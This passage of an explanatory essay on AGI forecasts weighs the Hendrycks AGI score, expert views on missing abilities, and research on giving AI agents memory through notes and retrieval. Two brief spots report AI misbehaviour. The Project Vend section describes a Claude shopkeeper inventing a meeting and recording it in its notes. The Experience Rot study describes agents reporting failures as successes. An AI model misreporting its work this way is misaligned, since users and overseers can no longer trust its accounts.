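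Neither benchmark covers tax returns, and a company may have a better system that it hasn't released. Still, the full version of the forecast probably won't come true by its deadline. Patel predicted impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but no AI that could handle a week-long project of this kind, and so far he has been right. It is too early to judge his even bet on 2028.

The accounting results also support Greenblatt's claim that something other than learning on the job holds AI back. Benchek and colleagues classified 59–79% of the three best models' failures as errors of reasoning, and because the companies were invented, a human newcomer would have had no experience of them either. But the models' inconsistency gives Patel some support. One model got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, far more than any model got right every time. A person who has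 reconciled a set of accounts correctly can usually do it again, while the model starts each attempt afresh.

Greenblatt's three-hour limit for software is long out of date. AI has since progressed to tasks of about a working week without learning on the job as people do, which is good evidence that other weaknesses were holding it back in programming. The evidence is weaker for the jobs Patel had in mind, where results are harder to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

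Nobody can check Patel's 25% estimate, because AI progress didn't stop. Kokotajlo's date for continual learning is two years away, but two other forecasts can be checked sooner. Douglas expected models to begin learning on the job by about May 2027, and in AI 2027 a crude first version arrives early that year. Patel and Kokotajlo have both since moved their broader forecasts earlier. Patel's 2030 date for AI that matches the best experts in every field is two years earlier than the date he had given for AI that learns an office job.

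## Autumn 2025: a score of zero for memory, and experts who disagreed about what was missing

Patel and his critics had no common measure of how much AI still lacked until *A Definition of AGI* appeared in October 2025. The paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, split the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten categories, each worth ten points, and set AGI at 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

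The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Nearly all major intelligence tests now at least roughly follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests to AI, and anyone can grade a model by hand on the adapted versions.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
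|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
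| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked, memory storage accounted for ten, speed for seven and made-up answers for four. It lost the points for speed mainly because it was slow with images and sound. To get the four points for made-up answers, a model that isn't searching the internet has to invent fewer than 5% of its answers to a set of factual questions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 invented more than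 30%. Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.

### Two days later, in a new session

In the memory tests, the AI sees some material, then gets 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience before the tester asks about the material in a new session with external tools switched off. Four of the ten points are for linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall.

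In one test, a user tells the AI to sign formal emails "Best" and emails to a partner "Love", and a week later the AI has to do so without a reminder. In another, the AI learns a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset and later has to apply it on request. In a third, the AI hears a list of 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must have been on the list.

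GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed all of these because, as with the shop manager's assistant, nothing from the first session reached the second.

A saved note would fix several of these failures, since a phone number or an email sign-off fits on one line. But the rules forbid external tools, giving internet search as the example, and don't make clear whether a product's own notes count. The score of zero therefore depends partly on what the testers allow.

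Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to exclude such help. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For instance, long context windows make up for missing long-term memory. Searching a database makes up for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a continually updated store of private experience. The researchers warn that mistaking these workarounds for real ability leads to bad forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

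The warning about workarounds applies best to forecasts that use the paper's definition of AGI. Someone who wants to know when AI will do an accountant's job should count a workaround if it gets the accounts right.

A more serious weakness is that the published memory tests measure recall, not whether the AI gets better at a task through practice. An AI with a perfect memory for names, stories and preferences could pass all of them and still edit video no better after six months than on its first day. Patel found this kind of improvement lacking in the tools he built for his podcast. The blog post *Continual Learning* makes a similar distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten mental faculties, with learning and memory as separate entries.

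Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from economic milestones such as "Replacement AI", which does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also distinguish it from "Recursive AI", which does all AI research alone. Recursive AI might manage its experiments with files and long contexts while scoring zero for memory storage, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to when AI research will run without people.

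### What one zero should cost

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. An AI that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that its amnesia would severely limit it. A family of averages called power means can make a weakness count for more:

*score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the ten scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), which is zero if any score is zero.

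For GPT-5 with *p* at 0.5, the square roots of the ten scores add up to about 7.0. Dividing by ten gives 0.70, and squaring that gives 49%.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Exponent 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for zero in memory storage | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage | 60% | 57% | 54% |

The last row shows how much the score depends on the formula, since the same modest advance in memory adds three points to the ordinary average and 54 to the geometric mean.

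In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposed averaging the results for every exponent from −1 to 1, so that a high score requires balanced abilities. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. The AI that is perfect except for memory would score under 40%.

These figures are less exact than they look. Zero can't be raised to a negative exponent, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%, and a number a thousand times smaller would have halved that. Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 57%. But solving those puzzles doesn't require memory from one session to the next, so this doesn't show that the formula gives memory the right weight.

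How much a zero should lower the total depends on the work the AI is meant to do, so no single formula can be right for every case. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The ten scores are more useful for forecasting, because AGI may not arrive until the weakest necessary ability is good enough.

### Whether tests made for people suit machines

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also criticised the equal weights, arguing that a system that can't retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence, while a slow system can still learn and reason. But the paper's example weights give memory storage only 7%, less than the 10% it gets under equal weighting. With Reynolds's weights, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 64%, and the AI without memory would score 93%.

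The low weight comes mainly from human data on how closely each ability correlates with the others. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has a working long-term memory, so differences between people are weak evidence of what would happen without one. Similarly, a survey of cars would not show that wheels matter for speed, because every car has them.

Reynolds's better suggestion is to retest abilities after a delay and in new conditions. One proposed measure is whether a system retains taught facts from session to session without outside help. Another is the correlation between its pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a change in conditions. The second could mislead on its own, because a system whose score halved in every ability would keep the same pattern and get full marks for stability.

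*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more basic doubt about whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, even when standard instructions make it repeatable. A person who remembers a phone number for two days can usually remember an address or a complaint as well, but a program that saves phone numbers to a file may be able to do nothing else.

Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to refer to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The usual figure in people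 is 40–60%.

If one factor drives most abilities, a general improvement may close several gaps at once. The fall to 64% would suggest that this is becoming less true, but four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. The early figure was also probably too high, because later models in the sample were better at nearly everything. None of the four benchmarks tests memory between sessions, so the study can't show whether that gap will close along with the others.

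No model from 2026 has an official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the best-known figure for the distance to AGI comes from a model that was already a year old.

### From a score to a date

The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, it would rise another 38 points and reach 95% in about three years, around September 2028. Khoja and Hiscott reached a similar forecast by considering each ability in turn. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

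They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, while people average 88.9%. At that rate, a model would match the human average in another ten months. Problems with visual puzzles may also come more from trouble perceiving the images than from poor reasoning, because models do much better when someone describes the puzzle in words.

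The exception is memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning model, but smaller than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This matters for the extrapolation because none of the 30 points came from memory, and a model can't pass 95% without earning more than half the points for it.

*Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion from the same score of zero. Because memory showed no upward trend for forecasters to extend, the post calls any confident date for AGI an illusion. That goes too far, because a pass-or-fail test can stay at zero while the underlying methods improve, as they had with SEAL a few months earlier. Khoja's dates still depend on a judgement about how soon researchers will find the breakthrough, and the score adds little to that judgement.

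### Six experts and their main gaps

Well-known researchers disagreed about how to reach artificial general intelligence, as well as when it would arrive. Some thought that language models needed a few more parts, while others thought the whole approach was wrong.

| Expert | Main gap | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | Several, including continual learning and using a computer | About a decade, for agents that can work like an employee |
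| Richard Sutton | Learning from experience in pursuit of a goal | None given to Patel |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalising well from little experience | 5 to 20 years, for AI that learns as well as a person |
| Demis Hassabis | Consistency, memory and planning | 5 to 10 years from 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | Reasoning reliably about unfamiliar cases | Bet against 2027 |
| Yann LeCun | Understanding the physical world | At least a decade from 2024 |

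Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the broadest list of what was missing. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel in October 2025, he said that agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and sound poorly, struggled to operate a computer and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought all of these problems were solvable but hard. His estimate of a decade was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

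One of the failures was an agent Karpathy had worked on at OpenAI, which operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It failed because a system pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Such agents became practical only after researchers had built language models to start from. Karpathy suspected that other necessary parts were still missing, as language models had been then. He later wrote that ten years should count as an optimistic forecast for AGI.

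The interview also suggests why a model uses what is in its context window so much better than what it learned in training. Patel gave the example of Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 16 bits per weight, the model has about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. In the context window, it uses about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

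The comparison helps explain why a page of notes can work better than retraining, although it measures storage space rather than useful information, and much of what the context stores is probably redundant. Karpathy also thought that models might reason better with fewer memorised facts, and wanted to separate out a "cognitive core" that kept only their ability to solve problems.

In February 2026, within five months of the interview, he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work until December. Their improvement removed much of one objection, but only for programming, where agents can often test their own work.

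A few weeks before Karpathy's interview, Sutton told Patel that language models learn to imitate what people write, have no goals of their own, and get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He wanted a system that learns continually from the results of its actions, as animals do, and thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His work on continual backpropagation was a step toward such a system. If he was right, adding memory to a language model would not lead to AGI.

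Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in much of the skill. He called training on internet text "crappy evolution" because it does a similar job for a language model. Patel objected that DNA is far too small to hold the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution must supply a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but said he wanted to build something useful and nobody knew how to rerun evolution. So even if Sutton is right about animals, AI may not have to work the same way.

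Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. He thought this caused several of these problems. He imagined one student who practises programming contests for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thought today's models resembled the first. In his view, a company could release an AI like a bright 15-year-old and let it learn its jobs in the world.

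His range of 5 to 20 years is appropriately wide, because it depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. If he is right about the single cause, progress could be more sudden than Karpathy's list of separate problems suggests.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, held a view closer to Karpathy's. Khoja and Hiscott note that in August 2025 he named memory as a key missing ability. He also stressed consistency, because models that could win medals in mathematics still made mistakes on school problems. His standard for AGI includes invention; one example is whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Few well-educated adults could do that, so his standard is harder to meet than that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

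In early 2026 Hassabis said that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. This was at most a small change from the five to ten years he had been giving in 2025.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, but he has long emphasized reasoning over memory. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, and he proposes combining them with programs that follow explicit rules. In late 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The bet, which has another year to run, covers tasks ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery. Only one of the ten, mastering a new video game within minutes or hours, directly tests learning quickly.

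LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave priority to understanding the physical world, though his list also included lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He often compared how much data children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model in 2024.

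The comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also learn to reason and talk. But one test, in which models judged whether the events in a video were physically possible, gave LeCun some support. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of autumn 2025 did only slightly better than chance, though the two expected ordinary engineering to improve this. LeCun kept his view and left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds models of the physical world.

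The main question for forecasts is whether memory can be added to a language model. Karpathy and Hassabis treated memory as one of several improvements to the existing approach. Sutton wanted learning from experience to be central from the start, and Sutskever wanted a better way of generalising. If Sutton or Sutskever is right, a model could pass every memory test in the definition and still be far from AGI.

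### What training for each skill reveals

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, looks at how AI companies spend their money. He points to the many firms that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which models rehearse tasks such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, rehearsing them in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

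He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who noticed that companies were paying experts such as doctors to write questions and model answers for exactly the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge compared this to earlier expert systems, for which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. The need for so much expert help made him expect AGI somewhat later.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a biologist does many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved, while a person can learn them from a few comments.

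Patel accepted that it's more efficient to teach a model to use common tools such as browsers once, during training, than to have every copy learn at work, but he argued that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. He found it "super implausible" that companies need to train only an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make AI learn like a person. The researcher would lack a child's ability to learn, he argued, and would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

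A company might have other reasons to do so. Suppose a practice environment costs $1 million and the skill it teaches earns $3 million a year. The environment pays for itself in four months, so it's worth building even if a better learner makes it obsolete two years later. The income can also pay for research on that learner. And if Karpathy is right that training does some of the work of evolution, a lot of practice before release doesn't prove that a system can't learn afterwards. The spending is good evidence that the models of 2025 learned poorly on the job, but weak evidence about how long that would last.

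Patel also took the AI companies' revenue as evidence that their models could not yet do what knowledge workers do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if their models could do the same work. OpenAI alone was taking in about $20 billion a year at the time, so the gap was closer to a thousandfold. He rejected the explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. They hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI that could read all of a firm's messages in minutes should be easier to take on than a person.

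Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, because competition can push prices far below the value of the work. If an AI does $100 of work for $1, only the $1 counts as revenue. But a thousandfold gap is too large to attribute to low prices without evidence, and it fits Patel's claim that models were becoming impressive faster than they were becoming useful.

He expected continual learning to improve gradually, much as in-context learning had since GPT-3 in 2020. He thought a company would probably release a first version in 2026, and human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He thought AGI would come within a decade or two, defining it here as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

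The essay also toned down his June prediction that a model learning from all its copies might quickly become superintelligent. He expected rivals to copy each advance and experience to bring diminishing returns. For example, the first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal at work, but the millionth would rarely see anything new.

Within a year, AI's success in mathematics had persuaded Patel that automated research could come before human-like learning after all, which led to his 2030 forecast.

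## 2025 and 2026: giving models memory through notes and retrieval

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing memories, under rules that excluded external tools. Companies were already working around this limitation in everyday use. A released model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns must be stored outside the model, as text, code or data, until software loads it back into the context window.

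The simplest approach is a longer context window that holds the whole history. An assistant that adds 10,000 tokens each working day would fill a million-token window in 20 weeks. Models tend to miss details in the middle of the text long before the window is full.

Compaction postpones the limit by replacing older messages with a summary. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how an agent called OpenClaw summarises old messages and keeps recent ones word for word. Before summarising, OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important information to files, because the summary will leave things out.

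Those files work like the shop assistant's saved note, except that the model writes them itself. Once they outgrow the window, software has to search them and load only the relevant parts, which is called retrieval. Some systems look for matching words. Others convert each note and each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists:

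*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

Suppose a request has the embedding (3, 4), a note about returned goods has (4, 3), and a note about the holiday rota has (4, −3). The note about returns scores 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the note about the rota scores 0, so the software loads the note about returns. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

### One correction, a week later

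When the shop manager corrects the assistant on Monday, it has to recognise that leaving out returns is a lasting rule and write it down in a general form. A note reading "subtracted returns from Monday's total" would be little help on Tuesday. If the session runs long, compaction may also shorten the exchange to "fixed the sales total" and lose the rule.

The following Monday, the manager asks for "weekly revenue after refunds". A search for matching words could miss a note about "returns", and a search by meaning could rank it below dozens of other notes about sales. Even if the note reaches the context window, the model still has to apply it. If writing, summarising, finding and applying the note each work 95% of the time, the correction takes effect only about 81% of the time.

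The rule may also stop being true. Suppose that on Friday the shop's till software starts subtracting returns automatically. The shop sells $5,000 of goods and takes back $400, so the till shows $4,600. The assistant follows its note, subtracts the $400 again and reports $4,200, whereas an assistant with no memory would have copied the right figure.

*Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents in much the same position. After the agents had used a tool successfully in one to ten short tasks, the researchers changed it without telling them. Agents with experience had stopped checking their results, so they reported failures as successes. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Neither labelling notes with version numbers nor pointing the agent to the documentation reliably helped. Checking the stored result was reliably helpful, but it took extra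 calls to the model. In the shop, this check would mean comparing the total with the receipts from time to time.

Correcting the original note may not be enough either. If the assistant has used the old rule to write a sales forecast, the forecast needs correcting too. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking each memory to its evidence so that when one memory is corrected, a system can find the others that depend on it. It also separates the question of whether a record is still true from whether a search can find it. Deleting old notes saves space but can remove information that is still true.

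### ChatGPT's memory and a month running a shop

ChatGPT's memory, the best-known product of this kind, has had the same problem. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the first version, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and usually only when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes then went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from past conversations without being asked. An improved version, which began rolling out in mid-2026, can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored.

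OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT remembers facts from earlier conversations, follows preferences and allows for the passage of time. Its success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 memory system to 82.8% with the new one, according to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026). The memory system also became about five times cheaper to run for free users. Like the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's tests don't measure whether ChatGPT gets better at a person's work.

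An agent also has to remember its own decisions. *Project Vend* describes an experiment in spring 2025 in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so the model kept notes on things such as its balances and expected cash flow. These helped it keep trading, but it didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also invented a meeting with Anthropic's security staff and recorded it in its notes. Customers kept asking for discounts, so the model may have brought them back because it was easily persuaded as much as because it forgot. It was also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

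### Measuring improvement from experience

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory on sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. These sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents learned than ordinary sequences with no guaranteed overlap, which barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. With ordinary sequences and unfamiliar test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. An agent whose work varies a lot from day to day may therefore gain less from notes than most demonstrations suggest.

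The most detailed results come from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with six kinds of work, including fixing software, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused, so an agent that uses three scores 0.8. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

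Total reward would mix up learning with ability, as Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, points out, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system a second time and clear its memory after every problem. They measure the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

*gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without)*

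On the database questions, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned a total of 22.1 with memory and 8.2 without, out of a possible 40. Its gain was 13.9 ÷ 31.8, or 44%. Averaged over all six kinds of work, no system did nearly as well. The table compares the gains in the June 2026 paper with those on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard late in the year:

| Memory method | Model | Gain in paper | Gain on leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
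|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
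| ACE, an evolving playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the plain history with the same model and learned less than half as much. The result is less clear for Mem0. Its gain was level with that of the plain history in the paper and higher on the leaderboard, but its total reward was lower on both. These differences in gain are smaller than the margins of error, which are 6 to 9 points. The GPT-5.4 notepad's gain also doubled between the two versions, so individual figures are somewhat uncertain.

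The sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping everything in the context window, but years of work would not fit there. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so nobody yet knows whether 25% is far below a human score. The leaderboard still lists only the 12 systems from the paper and no GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

Notes sometimes made performance worse. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 317 without memory and 115 with a notepad. Claude Code, running the same model, improved from 285 to 343 with memory, so the drop came from how the system used its experience, not from the experience itself. In the sales task, one agent decided from a single round of feedback that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast no growth for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated them and forecast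 growth of about 16% a year.

In another case the agent had the right information but didn't use it, a mistake that better storage would not have fixed. It was estimating survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies, each of which recorded only some of the relevant facts. By the fifteenth study, earlier ones had covered much of what the current one left out. But the agent dismissed 28 of the groups as irrelevant to the current study and gave them all the same estimates.

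Several newer benchmarks test later models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which sets office assignments that build on earlier ones, found in October that learning across tasks was still a key challenge for agents. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares how eleven models learn unfamiliar games over repeated attempts. Epoch AI gives models eight practice rounds of a card game before two that count.

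### Facts that change and lessons that go wrong

Memory can help or hurt an agent, depending on what else the agent can see. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) separates two situations. An agent can't fulfill a request to "book my usual airline" without a stored preference, so even an unreliable memory may help. But if a calendar shows that a meeting is in Room B, the agent doesn't need memory, and an old note naming another room can only mislead it. A study could make memory look good or bad by choosing mostly one kind of question.

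Some memory systems often give outdated answers when facts change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested this by including outdated values among the possible answers. With a small model, four methods, including keeping the whole history, led to the outdated answer 61–66% of the time. For three of them, a stronger model changed that rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Systems with no memory chose outdated values less often, but mainly because they seldom gave a plausible answer.

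A system can delete old entries, but choosing which ones to delete requires good judgement. In *StaleBench* (2026), one system let a model rewrite or delete outdated entries. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the system lost only 1.3% of facts completely and answered 98% of questions correctly. With a smaller model, it wrongly deleted many more facts and answered 81% correctly. Checking every entry before each decision would be safer but is impractical. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models allowed only a few checks often relied on an outdated rule without checking it, though better methods for choosing what to check restored their accuracy.

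The lessons a model writes for itself can get worse even if the facts stay the same. Dylan Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 turned correct solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles into written lessons and kept revising them. With these lessons, it failed 54% of a set of puzzles it had solved without any memory. The same solutions produced different lessons when the model revised them on a different schedule, so the rewriting caused the problem. An agent that only kept or deleted the original records did at least as well as every agent that rewrote them.

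*Hippo* (2026) seems to conflict with that finding. It found that agents that kept adding experiences without consolidating them lost their early gains and eventually did worse than agents with no memory. Its own system compares several attempts at the same task, keeps selected lessons and revises old guidance. This improved results in all three settings tested. The two findings are compatible if the problem is careless memory management. Zhang's best agent also deleted records, and Hippo's revisions were based on evidence from repeated attempts. Careless management also spreads errors because agents tend to repeat what they find in memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using later results to judge which memories to keep.

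Whether stronger models make better use of notes matters a great deal for forecasts. *REM* (2026) gave five coding agents records of earlier work. The records helped agents of middling ability but lowered the strongest ones' scores by several points, although each model had only one run. *Claude Fable 5*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's announcement of that model, reports instead that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8. These results could both be true, because a strong coding agent may already know how to do the task and only be distracted by old records, while a model that uses information from earlier sessions well does better on tasks that depend on it.

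### Whether good notes amount to learning

In September 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson defined AGI as "AI that learns continuously" and said that current language models don't qualify. The software developer Manton Reece accepted the definition but thought memory had become "almost indistinguishable from learning" (Reece, 2026). He was describing 7 megabytes of notes that his coding agent had built up. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 1.75 million tokens, so the agent's performance depends on finding the right notes as well as having them.

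Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make the clearest case against treating notes as memory in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare an agent's notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner looks something up, whereas a lesson someone has absorbed is always available. They also cite a classic finding that beginning physics students group problems by appearance, such as those with a slope, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy. In their view, saving more cases gives an agent more examples to look up but doesn't make it an expert.

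They support this with a mathematical argument about combining ideas. Suppose a field has 100 concepts, and a rule unknown to the model determines what happens when any two of them combine. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950, pairs. The agent gets a pair right if its notes contain the answer. For other pairs, suppose that examples from the notes let it reach at most 60%. Its overall accuracy is then at most:

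*share of pairs in the notes + (1 − share of pairs in the notes) × 0.6*

To reach 90%, the notes have to cover three-quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700 examples. A model that learned the rule by changing its weights might need far fewer if the rule was simple.

The argument depends on the 60% figure. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context window, it may reach 90% with hardly any notes, and changing the weights would then have no advantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they have not tested the idea on a leading model with equal computing power for both methods. They also think notes were the right choice for products, because people can inspect, correct and delete them.

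In some experiments, retrieving notes works better than training the weights. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) tested an embodied agent, one that acts in a physical or simulated environment. Retrieving past experience raised its success rate by 34 percentage points with no change to its weights. In the comparison the researchers specified in advance, retrieval beat training the same memories into the weights by 23 points. The gap may be due more to a weak training method than to a general limit of weights, but it shows that learning in the weights is not always better.

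*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* offers a way to settle such disputes with a benchmark. It tests whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knew, bring the fact up when it is only indirectly relevant, replace an outdated belief, and recognise what it doesn't know. A system that did all this from notes would have most of what people want from learned facts.

The answer also depends on what the system has to learn. Notes suit facts, such as the shop's opening hours, and procedures, particularly when the agent can save one as a program. A script that subtracts returns does so the same way every time, so the model only has to run it at the right time. The failures in the benchmarks mostly involved knowledge that could be written down. The agents saved the wrong lesson, relied on an old one or overlooked a good one, and better judgement could fix all of these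 without any change to how the memory works.

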